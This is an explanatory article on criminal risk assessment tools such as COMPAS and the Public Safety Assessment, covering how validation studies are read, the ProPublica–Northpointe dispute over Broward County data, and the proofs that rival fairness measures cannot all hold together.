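# Criminal Risk Assessment Tools and the Validation of Opaque Decision Systems

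## What criminal risk scores are and what it means to validate one

A criminal risk assessment tool is a formula or model that turns facts about a person, such as age and past convictions, into a score for the chance of a later event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. Judges, parole boards, prison staff and probation officers consult the scores when deciding whom to release and how closely to supervise them. *Pretrial Assessment Tools*, from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), a US programme that helps courts use one such tool, describes how the tools are built. Developers search large sets of past cases for facts associated with the event, then fit a statistical model that estimates the outcome for similar people in future. A score therefore reflects how often the event occurred in a group of past people with similar records.

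Much of the public argument dates from *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), which checked one commercial tool's scores against what defendants did over the next two years.

### Where scores enter a case

The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Risk Assessment Landscape*, a US Justice Department map of current practice, tracks six points where American officials use risk scores: before trial, in jail, in prison, at the release decision, on parole and on probation.

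Risk scores are first used within hours of an arrest, when someone must decide whether the person waits for trial at home or in jail. According to the Kentucky Court of Justice (2026), pretrial staff in Kentucky run a risk assessment within 24 hours of booking. The result, together with orders from the state's Supreme Court, determines who goes home under a release protocol before any judge reviews their case and who goes before a judge who sets bond.

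After a conviction, scores can reach the sentencing judge through the pre-sentence report, a background document that probation officers prepare. Michigan's *COMPAS at PSI Manual* (2017) explains how officers add risk results to it. In prison, scores help staff plan programmes. The First Step Act, a federal law, required a risk assessment tool for everyone in federal prisons. *Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) tested that tool, PATTERN.

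Risk scores bind some parole boards more than others. *Parole in Perspective* (Wang, 2025) found that most boards in the 35 states it covered use a risk tool at some point. Hawaii's board must release an applicant with a low-risk score unless it can show a reason not to. Month after month, the boards in Alabama and West Virginia granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended.

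England and Wales rely on a single government system, the Offender Assessment System (OASys). *UK Ministry of Justice secretly developing murder prediction system*, by the civil liberties group Statewatch, reports that OASys predictions inform sentencing, prison categorisation and probation. Staff completed 476,474 OASys assessments in the year to 12 January 2025, according to the Ministry of Justice's reply in *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2025). The total can include several assessments of the same person. The ministry planned to start replacing OASys nationally in 2026.

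The United States instead uses different tools in different places. Its most prominent pretrial tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). APPR's *Implementing the PSA*, with entries up to 2026, lists four whole states that have adopted it (Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah) and 148 counties and cities elsewhere. These places have a total population of about 94 million. That total counts all residents, though only people facing charges get a score, and it doesn't cover the use of other tools. The figures for pretrial tools of all kinds are older. In the fall of 2021, Mapping Pretrial Injustice, an advocacy project, found at least one in use in all but four states.

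Companies, foundations and governments make these tools. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the PSA, and Ohio and Virginia built their own tools. The American Jail Association's *Improving Pre-Trial Risk Assessment* lists these three as the most common before trial. Many such tools have only five to ten items, so they are cheap to run. States also adopt tools built elsewhere. Alabama, Missouri and Nebraska, for example, use Ohio's system for parole. A tool can lose accuracy when it is used in a place with different laws and people, which the association calls "predictive shrinkage". Some counties also alter the tools they borrow, and Mapping Pretrial Injustice's *National Tools* notes that they may not have checked the altered version on their own population.

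### COMPAS and the Public Safety Assessment

COMPAS is a commercial product of Northpointe, now called equivant. A profile by the US Justice Department's Bureau of Justice Assistance, *Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions (COMPAS)*, describes a proprietary tool from 2004 with 137 items and an interview, which takes about an hour. The questions cover criminal history, family, friends, work, housing, recreation and attitudes. Agencies pay for a subscription whose price depends on population. The product comes in versions for different stages of a case. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) traces the pretrial scale to 2,831 felony defendants in one Michigan county.

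Most of the 137 answers do not affect the risk score. In 2018, equivant objected to an article in the journal *Science Advances* that described COMPAS as a model with 137 inputs. The company's *Official Response to Science Advances* says that the risk assessment has six inputs and that most of the other items are "needs factors", which describe a person's problems and do not affect the prediction. The company did not publish the formula with this correction. Defendants answer questions about friends and hobbies but cannot tell from the form which answers count. The company has since released a revised version, COMPAS-R Core, and equivant's *Behind-the-Scenes* lists clear, easily explained item weights among the things customers wanted.

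The PSA needs no interview because it uses nine facts that court and police records usually contain: age at arrest, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was already pending, three kinds of prior conviction, recent and older failures to appear in court, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. APPR's *How the PSA Works* explains that the tool uses these facts to produce separate results for a missed court date, a new arrest and a new arrest for violence.

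The scores are simple to calculate by hand. A 21-year-old arrested for shoplifting might have another charge pending, one misdemeanor conviction and one missed court date in the past year. *PSA Scoring Grids*, a points table from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), gives this person 7 points towards the score for a new arrest: 2 for being under 23, 3 for the pending charge, 1 for the conviction and 1 for the missed date. The same record earns 4 points towards the score for missing court, which doesn't include age, and 2 towards the score for violence. Published tables then convert the first two totals to scales from 1 to 6 and the violence total to a flag that is either present or absent.

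Before a court system starts using the PSA, it must write a Release Conditions Matrix, a local policy that matches scores to conditions of release, such as supervision. The score is the tool's estimate, and the recommendation comes from the matrix. The judge makes the decision and can depart from the recommendation, which is called an override. Two counties can compute the same score for the same 21-year-old and make different recommendations. Criticism of "the algorithm" is often about the matrix, which local officials wrote.

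### Three sources of opacity

Few of these tools use models too intricate for anyone to follow, although people often call them black boxes. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on risk scores and judges, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use rely on older statistical methods rather than modern machine learning. Outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it is close to a weighted sum. The PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how much each factor shifts the odds of an event, and are rounded to whole numbers. The only exception in use that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found was at the Pennsylvania parole board, which used a random forest, a model that combines the output of many decision trees. One likely reason simpler methods are so common is that a few facts about age and criminal history contain little information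 for a complex model to use.

Even simple formulas can be hard to check, and the most common obstacle is secrecy. When the R Street Institute (2023), a think tank, compared the tools, it could list every PSA factor but only broad categories for COMPAS, because the company that makes COMPAS treats the specifics as proprietary. The Ministry of Justice refused to release the OASys scoring manual for a different reason, arguing that people who knew the criteria might shape their answers to get lower scores.

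Complexity can also make a score hard to explain, even when the model is public. If Pennsylvania published every decision tree in its random forest model, a defence lawyer would still struggle to say why a client scored high.

Some software has never been examined as it runs, and even the PSA is open to this problem. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to score by hand, to avoid human error, so a computer program produces the score the judge sees. The published weights show what that program should do, but not whether it does it or whether it receives the right criminal record. APPR does require each report to list the person's result on all nine factors, so a lawyer can recalculate the score for one client, but only an audit of the running system would show whether errors are common.

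### How to read a validation study

A validation study compares past scores with what the scored people later did. *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment* (Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg, 2025) is a recent example from New Mexico. It used court and jail records to track missed hearings and new arrests among felony defendants who had PSA scores and had left jail before their cases closed. Because booking and release records were poor, only 10,872 of 53,268 potential cases could be used. People with higher scores generally had worse outcomes.

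Such studies report several measures, all calculated from one small table. The example below uses 100 invented defendants, all released before trial, whom a tool rated high or low risk.

| | New arrest | No new arrest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Low risk | 10 | 60 | 70 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group with a new arrest, which is 25 of 100, or 25%. The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool rated high risk, which is 15 of 75, or 20%. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool rated low risk, which is 10 of 25, or 40%. Of the 30 people rated high risk, 15, or 50%, had a new arrest.

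The false positive rate and the share of high-risk ratings that are wrong are easy to confuse. Both count the same 15 people, but the first is 20% and the second is 50% because they divide by different totals. A critic can correctly say that half the tool's high-risk ratings were wrong, while its vendor correctly replies that it flagged only one harmless person in five. The choice of measure matters even more when researchers calculate the figures separately for Black and white defendants. A tool has predictive parity if its high-risk ratings are right equally often in each group, and error-rate balance if the groups have the same false positive and false negative rates. The 2016 dispute over COMPAS was largely about which of these a fair tool must have.

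Plain accuracy, the share of all ratings that proved right, is less informative than it sounds. The tool was right about 75 of the 100 people (15 plus 60), but a useless tool that rated everybody low risk would also be right about 75.

The rates also depend on the cut-off officials set between high and low risk. Suppose they lower it so that 20 more people count as high risk, 5 of whom have a new arrest. The false negative rate drops from 40% to 20%, but the false positive rate doubles to 40%, even though the underlying scores haven't changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat the choice of cut-off as a question of values, since it trades one kind of mistake for another, and no validation study can settle it.

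Calibration asks whether the event happens as often as the score implies. If the tool's makers state that "high risk" means a 50% chance of a new arrest, the check is

15 ÷ 30 = 50%

and the tool is calibrated at that level. Had they stated 70%, it would overstate the danger, even though it ranked people exactly as before. The PSA's 1-to-6 scales carry no percentages of their own, so researchers often test calibration within groups by comparing people with the same score: do men and women, or Black and white defendants, go on to have the event equally often?

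The AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures ranking alone. Pick one person at random who had a new arrest and one who did not. The AUC is the chance that the first had the higher score, with a tie counting as half. The table allows 25 × 75 = 1,875 such pairs. In 15 × 60 = 900 of them the person with the new arrest has the higher rating, and in another 825 the two ratings are the same, so

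(900 + 412.5) ÷ 1,875 = 0.70

where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. On a full scale of scores the AUC needs no cut-off, which is why validation studies favour it. In its 2018 reply equivant called 0.70 an increasingly accepted standard for well-designed tools. The invented tool meets that standard, and half the people it rated high risk had no new arrest.

Real tables, unlike this one, lack outcomes for people who were never released. APPR's *PSA Research* summarises a validation in Fulton County, Georgia, where 24% of released people had a new arrest, close to the invented base rate. But the county kept 13,965 people in jail for their entire pretrial period, and no one can know what they would have done outside. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines whose outcomes can be observed. A new arrest is also only a stand-in for a new crime,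 because arrest records show whom the police arrested and many crimes lead to no arrest.

### Three separate questions

Even a flawless validation study would leave most of the practical argument about risk scores unresolved. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people tend to conflate: whether the score predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than a judge would, and whether decisions improve when judges see it.

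Their notation helps show why the answers can differ. A tool's estimate is f(X), where X is the recorded facts, such as age and prior convictions. A judge's estimate is g(X, U, ε), where U is information no database holds, such as signs of remorse, and ε is noise from fatigue or a defendant's demeanour. Which estimate is closer to the truth depends on how well the tool and the judge each use X, and on whether what judges gain from U outweighs what they lose to ε. A high AUC does not show which is closer, because it measures only the tool's performance.

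A better risk estimate need not change the sentence, because the judge also weighs punishment and deterrence. A tool might predict well but still do worse than experienced judges, or it might predict better than they do but change nothing because they disregard it. To find out whether a score improves decisions, researchers have to compare decisions made with it to decisions made without it, ideally by assigning cases to one or the other at random. Kentucky's release protocol complicates this comparison because some people go home before a judge sees their file. For those people, researchers need to test whether the rule leads to better decisions than judges would make.

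## The Broward County dispute: one set of records, two verdicts

In 2016 a news organisation and a software company analysed the same records from Broward County, Florida, and reached opposite conclusions about whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

The dispute began with *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), an article from the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica. It compared two people arrested for petty theft. Brisha Borden, who is Black, was 18 and had four juvenile misdemeanours, and COMPAS gave her a risk score of 8 out of 10. Vernon Prater, who is white, was 41 and had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, and COMPAS gave him a 3. Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was in prison for breaking into a warehouse. Any tool that estimates probabilities will produce some pairs like this. ProPublica based its charge of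 bias on a statistical analysis that the same journalists published alongside the story.

### An audit without the formula

ProPublica could not see how COMPAS computed a score, so it compared the scores with what happened afterwards. Larson and colleagues chose Broward County because it was a large jurisdiction that used COMPAS in pretrial release decisions and because Florida had strong open-records laws. The sheriff's office responded to a records request with the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept only the 11,757 people assessed before trial.

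The scores did not include outcomes, so the team downloaded about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth, as Florida State University researchers had done in a 2010 study of COMPAS in the county. Typing errors in names and birth dates caused some false matches. The team found an error rate of 3.75% in a random sample of 400 cases.

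ProPublica then counted a new arrest within two years as a failure, because Northpointe's guide described the score as a prediction of a new misdemeanour or felony in that period. ProPublica left out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court.

Counting false positives also requires a single cutoff between low and higher risk, but COMPAS has three levels: low (scores of 1 to 4), medium (5 to 7) and high (8 to 10). ProPublica combined medium and high into "higher risk", citing the guide's remark that supervision agencies take more interest in both than in low scores. After excluding people with too little follow-up, it had 7,214 defendants. The table shows its counts for the two largest groups.

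| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, but rated higher risk (false positive rate) | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| New arrest, but rated low risk (false negative rate) | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Rated higher risk, and had a new arrest | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |
| Rated low risk, but had a new arrest | 532 of 1,522 (35%) | 461 of 1,600 (29%) |

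Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a higher-risk rating. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were far more likely than Black defendants to have a low-risk rating. The pattern was similar for the separate violence score, which had a false positive rate of 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

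The story's well-known description of COMPAS as "somewhat more accurate than a coin flip" is less sound. It was based on the 61% of people with higher-risk ratings who had a new arrest. But 45% of everyone in the data had one, so higher-risk ratings assigned by coin flip would have been correct 45% of the time, not 50%. Across all ratings, higher and lower, COMPAS was correct 65% of the time.

ProPublica also tested whether criminal history explained the gap. Larson and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that adjusted for age, sex, prior offences, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person was arrested again. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. This figure is a separate measure from the 45% false positive rate.

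### The case for COMPAS

Northpointe responded in July 2016 with a 37-page critique. The company, now called Equivant, still rejects the finding "unequivocally" in its *Response to ProPublica*. Northpointe's main argument was predictive parity. Higher-risk ratings came true about equally often for both groups (63% and 59%), and that is what a judge looking at such a rating wants to know. A false positive rate is calculated only among people who had no new arrest, and nobody knows who they are on the day of the hearing. Northpointe said such figures were of "no practical use" to people working in criminal justice.

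The company also called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores are distributed differently. In the Broward data, 51% of Black defendants were arrested again, against 39% of white defendants. A tool that tracks that difference will place a larger share of Black defendants above any given cutoff, including some who would not have been arrested again.

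Northpointe's other main claim was "accuracy equity", meaning that COMPAS ranked people about equally well within each race. The AUC supports this claim but doesn't resolve the complaint about false positives, because the AUC for Black defendants compares them only with one another. If COMPAS had added two points to every Black defendant's score (ignoring the ceiling of 10), the AUC would have stayed the same, but many more Black defendants would have reached the cutoff.

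Calibration tests can detect a shift of that kind. In September 2016 Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, reported such tests on 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's files. The three worked outside the company, one of them for the administrative office of the federal courts, and they said they were not endorsing COMPAS. They took their method from educational and psychological testing, where a test counts as biased if the same score means different things for different groups. On this view, a higher average score in one group does not prove bias if that group also has the outcome more often.

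The AUC was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Among people rated low risk, 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants had a new arrest. The shares were 53% and 56% at medium risk, and 73% and 75% at high risk. Adjusting only for age and sex, Flores and colleagues found that the odds of a new arrest for Black defendants were 1.45 times those for white defendants. Adding the COMPAS score to the model reduced the ratio to 1.09, which was not statistically significant. Each extra point on the ten-point scale raised the odds by about 30% in both groups.

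This is good evidence against one kind of bias. If COMPAS had exaggerated the risk posed by Black defendants, they should have had fewer arrests than white defendants with the same rating, but they had slightly more.

Their other objections vary in strength. They were right that ProPublica had made too much of one result, a difference between the races in how sharply risk rose with the score. The difference had a p-value of 0.0578, above the usual threshold of 0.05 even with a sample of more than 10,000 people. They also objected that ProPublica had tested the recidivism scales on the wrong population, because Northpointe had designed them for people on supervision after conviction. But Broward County was giving those scores to pretrial defendants, so the objection, if it holds, applies to the county's use of the scales at least as much as to ProPublica's audit.

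Flores and colleagues also objected to collapsing three risk levels into two, and to grouping medium with high. Their tables show that under ProPublica's grouping, the false positive rates in their sample were 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. When only "high" counted as high risk, the rates fell to 14% and 5%, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate rose from about two to nearly three.

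### Which row matters

ProPublica stood by its findings and replied that Northpointe had described the tool from the point of view of its customers, mainly judges. A defendant who will not commit another crime instead wants to know how likely the software is to label them dangerous anyway, and in Broward County that likelihood depended heavily on race. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a system could look unbiased to a sentencing judge and still be biased from the defendant's point of view.

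Both sides described the same table correctly. ProPublica relied on the top two rows, which group people by what they did and show how they had been rated. Northpointe relied on the third, which groups people by rating and shows what they went on to do. In *Debating Algorithmic Fairness*, an independent study of the dispute, Hamilton (2019) also traces the opposing verdicts to the choice of measure. Building a better tool would not have avoided that choice, because an imperfect tool cannot in general equalise both kinds of figure when base rates differ.

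ProPublica itself confused two error rates in its defence. Its reply states that 45% of Black "higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white defendants with similar scores. Those figures are the percentages of defendants with no new arrest who had been rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the rate was higher for white defendants.

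A more technical reply from ProPublica contains a related slip. It cites likelihood ratios, which measure how far a rating should shift the odds of a new arrest. The ratio for a higher-risk rating was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But the ratio has to be multiplied by the odds before anyone sees the rating:

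white: (966 ÷ 1,488) × 2.23 ≈ 1.45, or a 59% chance

Black: (1,901 ÷ 1,795) × 1.61 ≈ 1.71, or a 63% chance

A judge could learn more from the rating when the defendant was white, but Black defendants who received the same rating still had more new arrests. This does not affect the false positive and false negative rates, which ProPublica calculated correctly.

ProPublica also argued that COMPAS overestimated the risk of Black defendants and underestimated that of white defendants. It rated 59% of Black defendants higher risk when only 51% had a new arrest, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. This argument depends entirely on which scores count as higher risk. If only "high" scores count, the tables in Flores and colleagues show 27% of Black and 11% of white defendants rated higher risk, well below each group's arrest rate.

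### The uneven two-year cutoff

For three years, people on both sides used files with a serious mistake in them. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) identified the mistake by plotting the dates when defendants were scored. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody scored after 1 April 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. Yet the two-year file included people scored as late as December 2014.

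The cause was ProPublica's rule of keeping anyone it could observe for two years, as well as anyone who had a new arrest within two years. If two people were scored in October 2014, and one had a new arrest that December while the other had none by April 2016, ProPublica kept the first and dropped the second because two years had not yet passed. As a result, all 998 people in the file with a score dated after the cutoff had a new arrest.

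Removing them cuts the number of people with a new arrest from 3,251 to 2,253 and the overall rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. Barenstein recalculated the other measures by race:

| | Black: ProPublica | Black: corrected | White: ProPublica | White: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| Higher-risk ratings that came true | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| Low-risk ratings that came true | 65% | 73% | 71% | 78% |
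| False positive rate | 45% | 45% | 23% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 28% | 48% | 49% |

The mistake does not affect the false positive rate, because that rate covers only people with no new arrest, and ProPublica applied the cutoff to them correctly. It could have changed the false negative rate, but the 998 people had much the same mix of scores as the others with new arrests, with 62% rated higher-risk compared with 63% of the others. ProPublica's central finding therefore holds despite the mistake.

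The correction does change the predictive values. About half of the white defendants rated higher risk were arrested again, and the gap between the races grows from four percentage points to six, so Northpointe's parity is somewhat rougher than it looked. The correction also contradicts ProPublica's claim that COMPAS underestimated white defendants' risk. Barenstein's figures imply that COMPAS rated about 32% of them higher risk, while 30% had a new arrest.

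Northpointe found overlapping dates in the records of four people, an error that ProPublica admitted, but it missed the 998. Flores and colleagues missed them too, so the arrest rates they report are also too high.

### How the files became a benchmark

ProPublica published its data, and computer scientists adopted the dataset as a benchmark for comparing methods. By 2019 it was, in Barenstein's judgement, perhaps the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness. A typical paper proposes a way to make predictions fairer, tests it on the Broward data and reports an improvement.

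Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that researchers should stop using the data this way. Such tests rely on the recorded outcome being true, but the outcome here is arrest, which partly reflects where and whom the police patrol. Past arrests, which feed the scores, have the same weakness. The racial categories are also unreliable. For example, Hispanic is listed as a race, though it is usually classed as an ethnicity. Some problems are particular to these files, including the unequal follow-up that Barenstein found and a two-year window that extends past the end of many cases, when the pretrial decision no longer matters.

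Bao and colleagues also describe mistakes people make when they use the data without knowing the setting. One of them had several times reviewed papers that treated a high-risk prediction as the result a defendant would want, only because the files code it as the "positive" label. They blame the pace of computer science conferences, where authors may have less than a week to add an experiment that a reviewer asks for, and a free dataset with race labels is the quickest option. Once an influential paper has used the dataset, leaving it out looks suspicious. They recommend well-designed simulations for testing a general method, and work with criminal justice researchers for anyone who wants to make claims about courts.

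The advice has had limited effect. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of the field's data, says the files were extremely useful for drawing attention to fairness but are a poor all-purpose benchmark. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) acknowledges the objections but uses the data anyway, so that readers can compare its results with an earlier paper's. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) still presents COMPAS as its real-world case.

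Bao and colleagues criticize papers that use the files to demonstrate a method. Their criticism doesn't apply to studies of the tool itself, such as *The Biased Algorithm* (2019), which used the same data to test how COMPAS performed for Hispanic defendants. ProPublica had left that question largely unexplored, but the answer depends on how Broward's officers recorded ethnicity.

### The reach of a public-records audit

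Before 2016, outside checks of risk assessment tools were scarce. Larson and colleagues cite a 2013 review of 19 American tools in which Sarah Desmarais and Jay Singh found only one or two U.S. validation studies for most of the tools, often conducted by the people who had built them. ProPublica showed that outsiders could measure a secret tool's error rates for each race without the vendor's help. Because it released its files, others could dispute the analysis and eventually correct it.

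Such an audit depends on what officials record and agree to release, and this one might not have happened in a state with weaker disclosure laws. The number of people scored in Broward County drops sharply in June and July 2013. Barenstein traced the drop to the data the county supplied but could not explain it.

Researchers also cannot tell from records of scores and arrests why two people scored differently. ProPublica's regression adjusted for a few facts, and the 45% gap that remained could come from race, from something correlated with race, or from a questionnaire answer that the regression left out. To find out which, researchers had to try to rebuild the formula.

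ProPublica also did not test what judges did with the scores, or how they would have decided without them. Flores and colleagues, defending risk tools generally, argued that abandoning the software could make matters worse if judges relying on their own judgement are more biased than it is. The Broward files contain COMPAS's predictions for each defendant but no judges' predictions to compare them with.

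## Mathematical proofs: which fairness measures cannot hold together

In Broward County, only a tool that predicted arrests perfectly could have met both ProPublica's standard of equal error rates and Northpointe's standard of predictive parity. Several researchers proved this within a year of the dispute. The simplest proof uses only school algebra and the four cells of a validation table.

### One equation from four cells

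Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, tied the rival measures together in one equation. Take any group of N people with known outcomes. The tool's high-risk ratings are either true positives (TP), which a new arrest bears out, or false positives (FP), which none does. Four rates describe the group: the base rate p, the false positive rate FPR, the false negative rate FNR, and the positive predictive value PPV, which is the share of high-risk ratings that came true. The equation takes three steps:

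1. The group contains pN people with a new arrest, and the tool misses a share FNR of them, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
2. Correct and incorrect high-risk ratings occur in the ratio PPV to 1 − PPV, so FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The group contains (1 − p)N people with no new arrest, so FPR = FP ÷ (1 − p)N.

Substituting for FP and TP cancels N and leaves

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's counts, put into this equation, return its false positive rates:

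Black defendants: (1,901 ÷ 1,795) × (805 ÷ 1,369) × (1,369 ÷ 1,901) = 805 ÷ 1,795 ≈ 45%

White defendants: (966 ÷ 1,488) × (349 ÷ 505) × (505 ÷ 966) = 349 ÷ 1,488 ≈ 23%

The match is no evidence for or against COMPAS, because the equation holds for every such table. It becomes useful for working out what would happen if a tool performed equally well on two groups. The term p/(1 − p) is the odds of a new arrest, which the tool does not control. With base rates of about 51% and 39%, the odds were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. Now imagine a tool with a PPV of 0.60 and a false negative rate of 0.35 in both groups:

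Black defendants: 1.06 × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.65 ≈ 46%

White defendants: 0.65 × (0.40 ÷ 0.60) × 0.65 ≈ 28%

This tool passes Northpointe's test and misses the same share of future arrests in each group, but its false positive rates are still far apart. A designer can move the difference to another measure but cannot get rid of it. With the same base rates, the options look like this:

| Equal in both groups | Measure that must differ | Black defendants | White defendants |
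|---|---|---|---|
| PPV 60%, false negative rate 35% | False positive rate | 46% | 28% |
| PPV 60%, false positive rate 30% | False negative rate | 58% | 31% |
| False positive rate 30%, false negative rate 35% | PPV | 70% | 58% |

These base rates are uncorrected, and ProPublica's mistake over the two-year cutoff inflated them. With the corrected rates of 43% and 30%, the imagined tool would have false positive rates of about 33% and 19%. Both are lower, but the ratio between them is slightly larger.

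Chouldechova also calculated how unequal error rates affect penalties when a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount. Among people with no new arrest, the average penalty differs between the groups by that amount multiplied by the gap in false positive rates. If every higher-risk rating in Broward County had added 30 days in jail, Black defendants with no later arrest would have served about six more days, on average, than white defendants with no later arrest. The calculation applies only where a high score brings a penalty. Some agencies use scores to decide who gets help, so a high rating can be a benefit.

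### The theorem for full scores

Chouldechova's equation applies once someone has divided the scores into high and low. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result that needs no cutoff. They considered scores that are probabilities and set three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** among people in each group with a score of 30%, for example, 30% have the event.
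- **Balance for the negative class:** people who do not have the event get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people who do have the event get the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to a full scale of scores. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a tool can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

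The proof starts from the fact that calibration fixes the sum of a group's scores. If ten people each have a score of 30%, their scores add up to three, and three of them should have the event. Adding up all the score levels, a group's total score equals its number of events. Let x be the average score of people without the event and y the average score of people with it. Dividing the total by the number of people in the group gives

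(1 − p)x + py = p, or x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

Suppose that scores are calibrated and that people with the event average 0.60 in both groups. People without the event must then average 0.40 in a group with a 50% base rate and 0.27 in a group with a 40% base rate. When base rates differ, the averages for people without the event can match only if people with the event average 1. Everyone with the event then scores 1 and everyone without it scores 0, which is perfect prediction.

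Neither exception helps much in practice. Nobody can predict arrests perfectly, and equal base rates make the three conditions compatible but do not guarantee that a given tool meets them. Kleinberg and colleagues show this compatibility with a tool that gives everybody the same score, which would be useless to a court. Their theorem also applies to a judge who estimates each defendant's risk as a percentage.

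### How much room small differences leave

Courts rarely need two rates to match exactly. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a tool can nearly meet all three conditions only if the groups have nearly equal base rates or the predictions are nearly perfect. But "nearly" could allow large differences, and Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how large in *The Possibility of Fairness*.

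They divided each rate into hundredths and counted the combinations that satisfy Chouldechova's equation in two groups at once. When the groups had to match exactly on false positives, false negatives and PPV, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. Allowing differences of up to ten percentage points raised the count to 199,314. With a tolerance of five points, many combinations remained as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart. More combinations were possible when base rates were near 50% than when the event was rare, so a tool that predicts violent arrests would have fewer available than one that predicts arrests of any kind.

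The gap in Broward County was 12 points, so the equation allows a near match there. If white defendants had kept their false positive rate of 23%, false negative rate of 48% and PPV of 59%, Black defendants could have had 28%, 53% and 64%, five points higher on each measure. To get close to this with the existing scores, the county would have had to set a higher cutoff for Black defendants. COMPAS would then have missed 53% of the Black defendants who were later arrested, up from 28%.

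Bell and colleagues also tested real data on exams, loans, diabetes, employment and similar subjects, though none from criminal justice. Using known outcomes, they searched each dataset for a list of people to flag that would satisfy all three measures, and they often found one. For long commutes in New York, where base rates by race differed by 21 points, a suitable list could include anywhere from 5% to 55% of people. For a German exam in Ukraine, where rural and urban pupils differed by 18 points and the overall base rate was only 11%, they found none. Finding a list with hindsight proves that a fair selection exists, but not that a tool could find it before the outcomes are known.

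Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, relaxed the problem differently, by requiring calibration from the score but equal error rates only from the high or low label that a cutoff produces. They adjusted the Broward scores to remove the racial gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. This doesn't contradict the proofs, because calibrated scores can average 70% among the flagged members of one group and 60% among those of another, provided both averages are above the cutoff. The high-risk label is then correct more often in one group, so the adjusted tool fails Northpointe's test.

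Their method also has drawbacks. It processes each race separately and reassigns some scores at random, so two defendants of the same race with identical records could receive different scores. The match in error rates holds only at the chosen cutoff, or within a narrow band around it if the designer accepts less accurate scores. Better data make such adjustments easier, because more accurate scores leave more ways to satisfy both requirements.

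Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker condition than calibration. A tool can satisfy both Spanning and equal error rates in nontrivial cases.

### The case for a single threshold

A court usually cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, so someone has to argue for one of them. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, observe that ProPublica's article gives no clear argument for treating unequal error rates as discriminatory.

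In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue that unequal error rates often do not show that a tool is unfair. They assume that a fair decision-maker chooses a threshold of acceptable risk and applies it to everyone, so that two people with the same risk get the same treatment, whatever their race. But error rates depend on how risk is distributed within a group as well as on the threshold. One threshold, applied evenly to accurate risk estimates, will therefore usually produce different error rates in different groups.

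In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100 people each, and every person has a risk of either 20% or 60%. The tool estimates each person's risk correctly, and the court flags anyone above 50%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with 20% risk, not flagged | 50 | 80 |
| People with 60% risk, flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Base rate | 40% | 28% |
| PPV | 60% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 33% | 11% |
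| False negative rate | 25% | 57% |

Group A's false positive rate is three times Group B's, even though the court treats people with the same risk the same way. To close the gap, the court would have to flag some people in Group B with a 20% risk or stop flagging some in Group A with a 60% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can harm members of every group, including the one they are meant to protect.

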